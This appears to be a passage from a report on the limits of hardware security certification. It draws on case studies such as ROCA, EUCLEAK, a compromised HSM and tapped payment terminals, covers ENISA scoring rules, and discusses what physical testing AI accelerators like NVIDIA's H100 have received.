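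In its first analysis, quoted by Nextgov, NIST also attributed the vulnerability to the software that authorised decryption, not to the cryptographic module NIST had certified. It said it was investigating whether to change the certification process.

That answer was correct about the module's boundary, but it understated the hardware's part in the flaw. The drive released its data to anyone who sent the right fixed message, and it could not verify that a password had been checked. Updating the PC program alone would not have stopped a thief with different software, so a fix also had to change what the drive would accept.

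In *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, Schneier blamed the common misreading of the certificate as meaning that the product was secure. Level 2 meant only that the product used good algorithms and had some protection against tampering. But buyers of an encrypted drive want to know whether a stranger can read it, and the certification boundary excluded the step that determined this.

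Google researchers later examined encrypted USB drives more systematically. In *Attacking Encrypted USB Keys The Hard(ware) Way*, Picod (2017) graded attacks by their result, from a weakness to the break of one drive to a full break. He also graded attackers, from someone who happens to find a drive, through professionals, to a state-sponsored team. He listed what a drive should not keep in its memory chip, including the PIN in readable form, the AES key and the key used to sign firmware. He also wanted drives to verify the integrity of the partition that holds the unlocking tool, which an attacker might otherwise replace.

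Picod still thought certification was important, partly because it makes vendors disclose some of their cryptographic design, which helps anyone who audits the drive. But he concluded that current certification left many areas uncovered, and that security varied greatly even between models from the same manufacturer. As in the SySS case, the problem he described was the scope of the testing, so better testers working from the same list would not have fixed it.

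### A security module taken over through its commands

Hardware security modules do the same kind of work as IBM's coprocessors. Their users include certificate authorities, banks that verify PINs, telecoms companies and cloud providers (Campana, 2019, *Everybody Be Cool This Is A Robbery*). Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune worked in the security team of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. In June 2019 they announced that they had extracted every secret from one of these modules.

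Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 vulnerabilities in the module. The researchers attacked it through PKCS#11, a standard interface that programs use to have a module encrypt or sign data. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, reported that the researchers needed only to call the module's driver from the host machine. They bypassed its access control, loaded firmware that the vendor had not signed, and used that firmware to extract the keys. According to Ledger's *Improving the old fashioned bank security standards* (2019), a remote hacker could have done this.

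The vendor, Gemalto, confirmed five days after the first talk that the module was the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2, and patched the flaws. CERT-EU warned that updating a module an attacker had already taken over would not remove the backdoor. Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, wrote to customers of a rival vendor that the attack combined several security problems. Determined attackers typically combine flaws in this way, which is hard to reproduce by testing one requirement at a time.

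The module had a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 validation. Unlike the Cambridge attack on the IBM 4758's banking application, this attack apparently went through the module's own firmware. FIPS 140-2 also required modules to authenticate new firmware before loading it, so the product failed at something the standard covered. A tester can check that requirement by offering the module a file with an invalid signature and confirming that the module rejects it, but a module can pass that test and still contain a programming error that lets an attacker bypass the check.

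In 1999 the IBM team suggested a free-form attack by software specialists for the highest level. Ledger's researchers did roughly that to a Level 3 product. They never had to open the strong enclosure that Level 3 requires, so it made no difference.

### ROCA: weak keys from a certified library

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. A small chip takes a long time to find large random primes, so Infineon's software library used a faster method called Fast Prime. In 2017 researchers at CRoCS, a cryptography group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, showed that the primes from Fast Prime had a recognisable structure. The method could produce far fewer primes than the key length suggested, which made the search much shorter.

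The attack, known as ROCA, is entirely mathematical and needs only the public key, which people routinely publish, so the attacker never has to go near the chip. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* reports the researchers' estimates that, on average, one processor would take less than 45 days to break a 1,024-bit key and about 50 years to break a 2,048-bit key. The work divides easily among many machines, so 600 processors could break the longer key in about a month. At an assumed price of five cents per processor-hour, the 438,000 hours needed would cost about $22,000.

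Hackaday's *Bad RSA Library Leaves Millions of Keys Vulnerable* (2017) lists three vulnerable ranges of key length, the highest from 1,984 to 2,144 bits, and notes that some longer keys took less time to break than shorter ones. A 4,096-bit key was not practical to break.

Nobody knows exactly how many devices had the flaw. The researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, and Hackaday reported that the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher, or 76 million to 760 million. These figures count keys, not devices. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* reported that the flaw affected TPMs in millions of computers, as well as smartcards and security tokens from several vendors.

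CRoCS's *ROCA* says that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria EAL5+. Infineon says that BSI certified the function and that nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification, which makes it sound as though the evaluators looked for one. But *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), from the security company RSA, argues that the evaluation covered only whether Infineon had implemented the function securely, not whether Fast Prime itself was sound.

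The second account is more convincing. Even in its 2026 report on a newer Infineon chip, BSI said it had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. A smartcard laboratory tests thoroughly whether a key can leak from the chip, but with ROCA an outsider could calculate the key even if the chip leaked nothing. Testing whether the finished keys worked would not have revealed the flaw either, since a weak RSA key encrypts and signs as correctly as a strong one.

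Infineon stressed in *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* that the hardware was sound and that only keys generated on the device with the faster method were at risk. Yubico could therefore tell customers with the YubiKey 4, a small security token, that keys they had generated elsewhere were safe. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates. TPMs could receive new firmware through computer and operating system makers, but the affected smartcards had to be physically replaced, according to the company RSA. RSA expected both processes to leave attackers plenty of time.

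### EUCLEAK: a signature that took too long

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, which describes another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library. This one was a side-channel leak, the kind of flaw smartcard laboratories specialise in finding.

The flaw was in ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. To sign a message, the chip picks a fresh secret number k, which it uses once. The private key d stays the same. Part of the signature is

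s = (h + r × d) / k, calculated modulo a public number n

where h is derived from the message and r is the other part of the signature. Everyone can see h, r, s and n. With k and d both secret, one signature gives an attacker a single equation with two unknowns. If k leaks even once, simple algebra gives d, and the attacker can sign anything.

Dividing by k means finding its inverse. Infineon's library did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, whose running time depends on its inputs. To protect k, the chip first multiplied it by a random 32-bit mask. But Roche showed in *EUCLEAK* that the timing revealed enough to recover the masked number. The mask has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can try them all to find k.

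The attacker must have the device. According to NinjaLab, a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements close to the chip are enough to recover the key, which lets the attacker clone the token. Press reports at the time put the cost of the equipment at around $11,000. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) adds that the attacker might also need the victim's username, password or PIN to make the token produce a signature.

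Finding the flaw was much harder than exploiting it. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the original work as a two-year project with many dead ends. A finished YubiKey gives a researcher little freedom to experiment, so Roche looked for a more open product with a similar chip and found the Feitian A22, an old programmable smartcard. He used it to learn how Infineon's code worked and then demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci. ENISA's scoring rules cover attacks developed on a similar, more open product in this way.

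Both products used an SLE 78 chip, the generation that Infineon had pointed to in 2010 as its answer to Tarnovsky. The chip's internal encryption did not stop the running time of a calculation from depending on a secret.

### Fourteen years and eighty evaluations

According to NinjaLab, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. It was a side-channel leak, which was within the evaluators' scope.

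ENISA's current scoring rules make it unlikely that evaluators knew of the attack and judged it too difficult to matter. One expert found the attack in well over four months, apparently without confidential documents, which earns 10 or 11 points. The equipment adds 1 to 3, because it cost close to the €10,000 line between standard and specialised tools. Repeating the attack with full instructions might take from under an hour to a month, and this phase adds 4 to 14 points, including expertise and equipment. The total is 15 to 28, assuming that the chip's package adds no difficulty. This estimate is unofficial, but even its upper end is below the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires.

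So the evaluators probably missed it. They had an advantage over Roche, because the developer supplies source code, in which they could have seen which algorithm it used. The danger was also known. *Information on ECDSA signature generation*, from Infineon's competitor STMicroelectronics, describes how an academic team recovered keys from some STMicroelectronics TPMs by timing thousands of signatures. STMicroelectronics later said that EUCLEAK did not affect its certified products because they use a different algorithm that calculates the inverse in constant time.

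On the other hand, evaluators have to spread a few person-months over every class of attack, while Roche spent two years on one question.

The eighty evaluations also involved less scrutiny than their number suggests. Suppose each had been an independent search with a 10% chance of finding the flaw. The probability of all eighty missing it would be 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. With a 5% chance each, it would be about 1 in 60. Either the flaw was extraordinarily hard to see, or the searches were not independent. The second explanation is likelier, because recertifications and composite evaluations reuse earlier results. If only five of the eighty had examined this code afresh, with a 10% chance each, all five would miss the flaw 59% of the time.

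The flaw also affected FIPS-validated products. Yubico lists the YubiKey 5 FIPS Series before version 5.7 and the YubiHSM 2 FIPS, a small security module, before version 2.4.0 as affected. The laboratory's required tests probably could not have revealed the flaw, because a FIPS certificate doesn't require a leakage measurement and the signatures themselves were correct.

### Repairs, certificates and an attempt to repeat the attack

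Roche told Yubico about the flaw on 19 April 2024. On 21 May Yubico released firmware 5.7, which replaced Infineon's library with Yubico's own. It announced the fixed YubiHSM firmware on 2 September, the day before the public advisory. Customers cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, a restriction Yubico defends as a security measure, so keys already sold stayed vulnerable.

Yubico rated the problem as moderate, with a severity of 4.9 out of 10, and started no replacement programme. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that the company was turning down individual customers who asked for an exchange. The advice to owners was to keep their tokens safe and quickly deregister any they lose. That is reasonable for someone who fears a thief, but useless where the owner is the attacker, since nobody would report the device missing.

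One consequence Yubico describes has more to do with dishonest owners. Each token contains an attestation key, which proves to a website or employer that the token is a genuine product of a certain model. An attacker who recovered this key could make a fake YubiKey that passes the check. A governed AI chip that reports on its own use would depend on a similar proof.

Certification complicated the repair. When the advisory came out, the fixed version of the YubiKey 5 FIPS was still waiting for validation. An agency that could buy only validated tokens had to choose between buying the vulnerable version and waiting for the fixed one. Infineon had already written a patch for its library, but NinjaLab believed that the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

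BSI closed part of that gap within weeks by issuing three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The certificate for the SLB 9672 is dated 2 October 2024 and runs for five years at AVA_VAN.4. It followed an evaluation by TÜV Informationstechnik, and BSI (2024) describes it as the fifth recertification. BSI told heise online that it was still analysing other products that combined Infineon's chips and library. Some could receive updates, while others might need handling through risk management, meaning that people would keep using them with the flaw unfixed.

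German passports and identity cards were not affected. Some contained SLE 78 chips between 2013 and 2020, but BSI said that documents on the German market did not combine them with Infineon's library. Feitian's current products also use their own library, according to NinjaLab. The silicon was the same in each case, so a buyer who knew only which chip a product contained could not have told whether it was vulnerable. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) disclosed that another security token, the iShield Key 1, did have the flaw.

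In late 2024 a client asked the security consultancy NCC Group to reproduce EUCLEAK in two weeks. The commercial probe that Roche had used would not arrive in time, so the team made one from a thin cable and a piece of copper tube taken from a discarded heating part. This probe picked up the leaking signal, but the team ran out of time before it could record the signal cleanly enough to recover a key, Kondziela reported in October 2025.

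A good description of the attack saved the team nearly all of the two years that the original work took, and the most specialised part of the equipment turned out to be easy to make. But even skilled people with a published paper did not finish within two weeks. A paper is also less complete than the full instructions that ENISA's scoring assumes.

### Counting failures across thousands of certificates

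Four cases are too few to show how often certified products fail. The sec-certs project, also at Masaryk University, tries to find out with software that collects the public documents for Common Criteria and FIPS certificates and extracts details such as assurance levels and algorithms. The software then matches product names against the US National Vulnerability Database and traces which certificates refer to one another.

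Someone who learns of a flaw in one product can follow the references to others that may have inherited it. For example, sec-certs' *Infineon Technologies AG OPTIGA™ Trusted Platform Module SLB9672_2.0 v15.24.18954.00* links the TPM that BSI recertified after EUCLEAK to a 2026 certificate for newer firmware.

The project has found a correlation between certain security requirements and fewer, less severe vulnerabilities. This may reflect the kind of product more than the testing. A smartcard runs much less code than a firewall, so it would probably have fewer reported flaws even if no laboratory had examined either.

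Matching by name also has limits, because it depends on someone having reported the flaw and on the database describing it in terms that fit the certificate. For example, MITRE, which runs the numbering system for vulnerabilities, rejected NinjaLab's request for an EUCLEAK entry and published another one, whose description NinjaLab then asked it to change. A program that relies on the entry can find only the products that can be identified from it. The figure from Bakhtina's team for flaws disclosed after certification also leaves out smartcards, the products that laboratories test hardest.

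The published breaks are a biased sample in other ways. Researchers prefer targets they can afford, that will attract attention and that they are allowed to write about, so they are more likely to study a cheap, famous YubiKey than an expensive, little-known Level 4 coprocessor. Criminals and intelligence agencies don't publish their successes, and laboratories don't publish the flaws they find before certification, which are the best evidence that testing works. The number of known failures under each scheme is therefore weak evidence of which one is better.

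The effort each attack took is somewhat more informative. A simple program extracted the USB drives' data in seconds, while EUCLEAK took a specialist two years and still required possession of the token. Infineon's mask on k, though too short, is the kind of defence a vendor adds when it expects evaluators to measure the chip. The drives and the token are different products with different budgets, so testing doesn't explain the whole difference, but it probably made easy flaws rarer.

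Certification did not stop a single flaw from affecting every product built on the same code. ROCA and EUCLEAK both came from a single company's library, and each affected TPMs and security tokens from several vendors. A buyer who depends on thousands of identical chips would get little extra protection against this from a second certificate based on the first laboratory's results, and more from a second team that reads the code and attacks the chip without relying on those results.

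## Payment terminals and the Common Criteria rules for security boxes

A bank card keeps its secrets in a single chip. An AI server has processors, memory and networking parts on circuit boards inside a metal case, and opening the case exposes the chips and the connections between them. In this respect it resembles a payment terminal or a hardware security module, which Common Criteria classes as security boxes. Laboratories attack security boxes much as they attack smartcards, but there are more places to start.

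### Two payment terminals that had passed

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two of the most widely used PIN entry devices in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. A PIN entry device is the keypad unit where a shop's customer inserts a card and types a PIN. The researchers bought two of each model online for under $20 apiece, one to take apart and one to attack.

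During a payment, the terminal sent the PIN to the card without encryption, and the card sent the terminal a copy of the data on its magnetic strip. Anyone who recorded both could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw money in a country whose cash machines did not use chips.

Both terminals had serious defences. The Ingenico had a switch that detected when the case was opened, contacts that detected when the keypad panel was removed, and a circuit-board layer filled with fine sensor mesh to detect drilling from behind. Resin and a coarser mesh surrounded the processor. The Dione had a welded case, a contact that detected when it was opened, and resin around both the processor and the keypad, but nothing to detect drilling from behind.

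These defences mostly worked as intended and protected the terminals' cryptographic keys fairly well, but they left the line between the terminal and the customer's card exposed. An attacker could reach that line through a compartment that users opened to add expansion cards on the Ingenico, and through the unprotected back of the Dione. The researchers tapped both terminals with household items such as a paperclip and a needle, and attaching the tap took minutes with practice. For a BBC programme, they also tapped a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection.

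Visa had approved both models. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating the tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per terminal, the terminal would detect a PIN-stealing bug, inserting the bug would take over ten hours, or inserting it would cost over $25,000. According to the researchers, neither terminal met any of them. Visa's rules measured security by an attacker's time and money, as smartcard laboratories do, and this method gives the wrong result when evaluators overlook the cheapest attack.

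### Evaluated, but not certified

The Ingenico had also passed a "Common Criteria" evaluation for APACS, the British banks' trade association. The protection profile required the terminal to detect an added PIN tap with high probability or respond to it automatically.

In November 2007 the researchers sent a draft of their paper to APACS, Visa, both manufacturers and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that acted as Britain's Common Criteria certification body. They also asked for the evaluation reports. APACS refused to name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it, and said evaluations had to be done under non-disclosure agreements. It denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in use, arguing that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. Ingenico did not answer the questions, and Visa did not acknowledge the draft.

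GCHQ replied that reports on certified products must be public, but the Ingenico terminal had never been certified. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it outside the official scheme, and APACS had approved it on the basis of the laboratory's secret report. As far as the researchers knew, no certification body was aware of the work. GCHQ objected only to false claims of certification, so anyone could call a product "Common Criteria Evaluated".

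The lack of a certification body mattered because that body is the main check on a laboratory that the vendor chooses and pays. Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies should pay outsiders for each flaw they find in equipment the public has to rely on, $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. A careless laboratory would then cost the certification body money. The idea is good because it pays people to look for attacks that evaluators missed, but it might also make certification bodies reluctant to certify difficult products.

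Better supervision might not have been enough. The researchers doubted that any small, cheap terminal could meet the requirements, because a thief might hide a thin circuit inside the card slot, where no tamper sensor would detect it. They had not built such a circuit. They thought the banks should have encrypted the PIN instead of relying on the terminal to protect the line. British banks had chosen cards that could not support this, which saved them perhaps $1 a card on 70 million accounts.

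APACS said that few terminals had been compromised in practice. The researchers replied that defendants in two current criminal cases were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. Their shop demonstration showed that the attack worked, but not how often criminals used it.

### How European evaluators score a security box

Version 2 of ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) contains the current scoring rules, which were not yet binding when ENISA published them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025) included them among five updated documents for the EUCC, and the Commission adopted an amendment in December 2025.

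As with smartcards, evaluators add the points for finding an attack to the points for repeating it. The sums below assume the same category both times:

| Factor | Category | Finding | Repeating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Up to one day | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Up to one week | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Up to one month | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 7 | 12 |
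| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Expert | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Multiple expert | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Sensitive | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Samples (one in each phase) | Non-functional | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Functional | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Fully operational | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
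| | Specialised | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Easy (under an hour of access) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Moderate (under a day) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Difficult (a week or more) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| | None | Attack not possible | Attack not possible | – |

The thresholds also differ from those for smartcards:

| Resists attackers with this attack potential | Security box | Smartcard |
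|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–13.5 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 14–15.5 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-basic | 16–24.5 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 25–34.5 | 25–30 |
| High | 35 and above | 31 and above |

Evaluators can award points in the security-box test that a smartcard attack would not earn, so the higher threshold for "high" does not by itself make the test stricter. The half points come from scoring the samples an attack needs. A non-functional sample lacks the final firmware, a functional one has it but may contain only test keys, and a fully operational one would work in a real payment network. If an attack needs several samples of a kind, evaluators multiply the points for that kind by 1.5 for two, 2 for three or four, 4 for five to ten, and 5 for more than ten.

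An attack that uses up more than ten fully operational devices during its development therefore scores 20 points for samples alone. The smartcard table gives at most three points for the same phase, even if the attacker needs over a hundred chips. ENISA requires evaluators to justify the number of samples and expects most attacks on payment terminals to need only one or two to find and one to repeat. But the points depend on the type and number of samples, regardless of price, so they could greatly exaggerate the difficulty for someone who already owns thousands of identical devices.

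A separate factor, the window of opportunity, measures how long the attacker needs access to a device when someone might notice. Suppose an expert with specialised equipment needs more than a month to find an attack, using public information and two fully operational terminals, and a week to repeat it on one more terminal. The score is 16 + 14 = 30, which is "moderate". If the target is in a busy shop, the week of access adds five points, for a total of 35, or "high". If the owner carried out the attack in a private building, access would add no points, so the same device would resist only moderate attackers.

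Other factors add fewer points than they do for smartcards. Needing an expert adds five points across the two phases instead of nine, and taking longer than four months adds no extra points. ENISA's guideline also classes focused ion beam systems as specialised equipment, while its smartcard rules class the more expensive ones as bespoke.

By an unofficial estimate, the Ingenico attack would score roughly 13 to 26 points under these rules, far short of "high". The upper figure assumes that the attack took over a month to find and needed specialised measuring equipment. Seven to ten of the points come from the samples, although the researchers' terminals cost less than $20 each. At the upper figure, the terminal would still be rated as resistant to moderate attackers, even though the attack uses a paperclip.

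The points for knowledge have also drawn criticism. CEN-CENELEC's webinar *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2026) presented the planned European standard for security boxes. In the published list of questions, a participant complained that closed-source products get "free brownie points" under the current scheme. The advantage is usually small, because evaluators cannot count the same information again when someone repeats the attack. Three points could still decide a close case, and a vendor would lose them by publishing its design for outsiders to check.

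### Attacks on the enclosure

ENISA sorts attacks by physical scale: the whole device and its case, the circuit boards and their connections, and the inside of the chips. Most of the attacks it lists are on the case and the boards.

Evaluators consider whether an attacker could remove seals, screws and glued covers, or cut through the case and resin with machine tools, water jets, lasers or sandblasting. They also consider whether an attacker could remove the resin with chemicals, make holes through the mesh, use small explosive charges, disable sensors or falsify their readings. Some attacks target the circuit that erases the keys, or its battery, to try to stop the circuit before it can erase them. Evaluators can use X-rays and other imaging to find a route before they cut anything.

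ENISA warns evaluators not to underestimate slow manual work with a knife, because someone with steady hands and plenty of time can remove material very precisely without triggering a sensor. A FIPS laboratory's Level 3 coating test would not measure resistance to such slow, careful cutting.

An attack counts only when the attacker reaches something of value, such as a key or a PIN, so opening the case is not enough. Evaluators score the whole attack once, because adding up separate scores for each step would count the same skills and tools several times.

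The list has a large gap, because ENISA leaves advice on scoring software attacks and attacks on random number generators to later versions. Evaluators can still look for these attacks but have less shared guidance on scoring them. The attacks on IBM's banking application and the SafeNet module were both software attacks.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), on which ENISA based its version, has annexes for payment terminals, hardware security modules, smart meters and tachographs. The tachograph, which records how long a lorry driver has been at the wheel, is the closest of these to a governed AI chip, because the driver or haulage company may want to falsify its records. The annexes contain little detail, and the one on smart meters contains only a promise of future ratings. The rules for security boxes are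 therefore much less developed than those for smartcards, even though they cover more varied products.

ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of Hardware devices with security boxes* (2023) sets separate conditions for the laboratories that evaluate these devices. EU law also classes the devices as critical digital products. The definition, in Springlex's *Critical Products with Digital Elements* (2025), refers to products that handle sensitive data or perform cryptography and "consist of multiple discrete components".

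### Why enclosures fail differently from chips

Tarnovsky needed an ion beam machine to reach the tiny wires inside a chip, but the tracks on a circuit board are visible to the naked eye, and a person with ordinary tools can touch them once the enclosure is open. According to ENISA, almost every enclosure attack lets the attacker learn the board's layout and read any unencrypted data on its tracks.

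Encrypting the connections would reduce the damage, provided an attacker cannot switch the encryption off. Eight of the 15 bank cards that Drimer and colleagues examined had no digital signature on the list that tells the terminal how to check the PIN, so an attacker could alter the list and make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted.

A large enclosure also has more surface to defend. A terminal measuring 15 × 8 × 5 cm would have a surface area of 470 square centimetres, and a server measuring 80 × 45 × 18 cm would have 11,700, so a mesh around the whole server would have to cover 25 times the area without leaving a gap an attacker could use. The server also needs openings for cables and cooling. A designer could instead wrap only the most sensitive parts, as IBM did, but every connection leaving the smaller enclosure would then need its own protection.

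Maintenance creates openings that a sealed chip doesn't have. Anderson reports that in the 1980s, an engineer who came to change a security module's battery could disable its tamper sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Manufacturers solved this by moving the battery outside the protected area. The Joint Interpretation Library describes a similar weakness in tachographs, where the drawer for printer paper can leave a large hole into the device. The Ingenico's expansion compartment was another opening made for the user's convenience.

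An attacker can also keep the case and replace the electronics inside. In *Chip, Pin and Tetris*, Shostack quotes Drimer and Murdoch's warning that even perfect tamper resistance only stops an opened terminal from communicating with the bank. A criminal could still fit new electronics and use the terminal to collect customers' PINs. Key erasure therefore works only if somebody outside checks that the device still has its keys.

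Some enclosure failures happen because nobody is responsible for the whole product. An industry insider told the Cambridge researchers that the parts of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but the parts' designers had no guidance on how they fitted into the overall security. The core specifications for chip cards ran to 726 pages, with 2,126 more on testing and 810 from Visa. The researchers recommended a short public document stating the threats to the system and which part defends against each one. A laboratory could also use it to follow each secret through the device and check every boundary it crosses.

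An enclosure can protect ordinary components that have no defences of their own, which makes it attractive for a product with many parts. But under the Joint Interpretation Library's rules, evaluators measure power use and electromagnetic emissions from outside the box, on the assumption that the box keeps attackers out. An attacker who gets in may find chips that nobody has tested at close range.

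### Security boxes beside FIPS Levels 3 and 4

| | FIPS Level 3 | FIPS Level 4 | European security-box rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for passing | The module meets fixed requirements | The module meets fixed requirements and its envelope detects the laboratory's attacks | Every successful attack scores above the threshold |
| Tamper detection | Covers and doors | The whole envelope | Depends on the product's design and security claims |
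| Drilling and milling | Outside the coating test | Included | Included, with water jets, lasers and sandblasting |
| Side channels | No required leakage measurement | No required leakage measurement | Analysis from outside the box |
| Estimate of the attacker's effort | None | None | A points score, which the buyer sees only as a grade |

FIPS 140 Level 4 is stricter about the enclosure, because the product must detect entry from any direction. Under the European rules, a product with a weaker enclosure could still pass if its chips made the rest of the attack hard enough. The European rules are better suited to catching a flaw like the Ingenico terminal's, because a Common Criteria evaluator has to consider every place the PIN goes if the security target includes the PIN. A FIPS vendor could draw the module's boundary around the processor and leave the card line outside it, and the laboratory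 would then have no reason to tap the line.

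## What physical testing AI accelerators have had

NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used to train and run AI models, has a FIPS 140-3 certificate. Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation, gives the certificate number as #5446 and the overall rating as Level 2 in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. So a FIPS laboratory has tested at least one major AI accelerator against written physical requirements. But Level 2 requires only tamper evidence, so the certificate doesn't indicate that anyone attacked the silicon.

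### The H100's certificate

Corsec does not give the H100's physical security level, which could be higher than its overall level. Apple's Secure Key Store, for example, is listed as "SL2/PH3" (Level 2 overall, Level 3 physical) in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a 2026 copy of the CMVP's list of modules in laboratory testing. A buyer would have to look up the H100's physical level in the module's security policy.

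At FIPS 140 Level 2, a single chip needs an opaque covering that shows damage if someone tries to get through it, and the chip's ordinary package can meet this requirement. Visible damage is little use against an owner who tampers with the chip in private. Even a Level 3 physical rating would not mean that the laboratory had measured side-channel leakage or tried a voltage glitch.

The validation also took almost two and a half years. The H100 joined the list of modules in testing on 22 February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* of August 2025. atsec dates certificate #5445, the one just before NVIDIA's, to 28 July 2026 and #5461, a slightly later one, to 5 August, so NVIDIA's was issued at about that time. By the time the H100 was certified, NVIDIA had been selling the next generation, Blackwell, for some time, and the H100's certificate doesn't cover Blackwell chips.

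Corsec says that FIPS validation provides "a high degree of product security, assurance, and dependability", but NIST (2025) notes on a list of new certificates that its certification mark does not imply endorsement by the US or Canadian government.

### Other modules and a Common Criteria certificate

Several companies that make AI accelerators have put other products through the same system:

| Product | Company | What it is | Status |
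|---|---|---|---|
| Vera PSC Cryptographic Module | NVIDIA | Security block for a newer processor | CMVP review began on 16 September 2026 |
| Versal ACAP | AMD | Reconfigurable chip | In laboratory testing, listed since August 2025 |
| Google HSM | Google | Hardware security module | In laboratory testing in August 2025, listed since December 2024 |
| Nitro Card Security Engine | Amazon Web Services | Security engine for a server card | Final stage of CMVP review on 5 June 2026 |
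| DRIVE OS virtualization software | NVIDIA | Software for vehicle computers | Common Criteria certificate, EAL4+, February 2026 |

The first row comes from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the Vera module and the fourth from its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the Nitro engine. Neither entry gives a physical security level. PSC probably stands for "platform security controller", a small processor that manages keys and start-up for the larger chip around it. None of the five products is a data-centre accelerator, so a buyer can't infer from them how well AMD's Instinct accelerators or Google's TPUs would resist a physical attack.

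NVIDIA's Common Criteria certificate covers software, which someone who saw only the company's name and the grade could easily miss. According to sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, the plus sign in EAL4+ stands for ALC_FLR.1, a process for fixing flaws. The vulnerability analysis therefore stayed at AVA_VAN.3, the standard level for EAL4 and two levels below a smartcard's. The laboratory, SGS Brightsight, also evaluates smartcards, but it had little reason to attack silicon when evaluating a software product.

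### Validating one block inside a larger chip

An accelerator contains tens of billions of transistors, and only a small fraction of them do cryptography. Guidance item 2.3.B lets a vendor validate the cryptographic block alone, as a "sub-chip cryptographic subsystem". The vendor draws the module's boundary around that block, and the laboratory checks its algorithms, keys, self-tests and interfaces.

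In the physical tests, the laboratory examines the outside of the whole chip rather than the block alone, because nobody can put a seal around one part of a piece of silicon. The physical level on the certificate therefore applies to the package. It doesn't show that the block has its own shield or would protect its keys from someone who had already removed the package.

This is a sensible way to test cryptography, because a small block is easier to examine thoroughly than an entire accelerator, and the vendor can change unrelated parts of the chip without repeating the tests. But a buyer can mistake the block's certificate for one that covers the whole chip.

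Suppose an accelerator counts the operations it performs, and a validated block signs the total so that an outsider can check it. The laboratory confirms that the signature is correct and that the signing key stays inside the block. But the counter is outside the validated boundary, so if the owner alters the number on its way to the block, the block will put a valid signature on a false number. The encrypted USB drives failed in a similar way.

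The accelerator's memory can also fall outside the boundary. NVIDIA's H100 has the processor and 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in a single package, so an attacker cannot reach this memory through a slot on the circuit board, as they could with ordinary server memory. A validation of the cryptographic block would not test this protection. The links to other GPUs leave the package and cross the board.

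On 27 February 2026, NIST changed item 2.3.B to let a vendor put several sub-chip blocks on one certificate if they meet the conditions in the CMVP's management manual. NIST described this as an administrative update. A certificate might now cover both the block that starts the chip and the block that encrypts its links, which would save paperwork and show buyers more of the design in one place. The wiring between the blocks and the logic that controls them remain outside the tested boundary, so a longer list of blocks could make the coverage look more complete than it is.

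### Threat models for confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. The work runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the server's administrator should not be able to read. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this lets one company run the chip, another secure it and a third control the data. For example, a bank could run a model on a cloud company's GPUs without revealing its customers' records to the cloud company.

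The bank needs proof that the protection is on, which it gets through attestation. The chip signs a report on its identity and firmware with a private key, and the bank checks the signature before sending any data. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses and destroys every other copy during manufacture. NVIDIA says that software, firmware and the host system never have access to the key on Blackwell chips.

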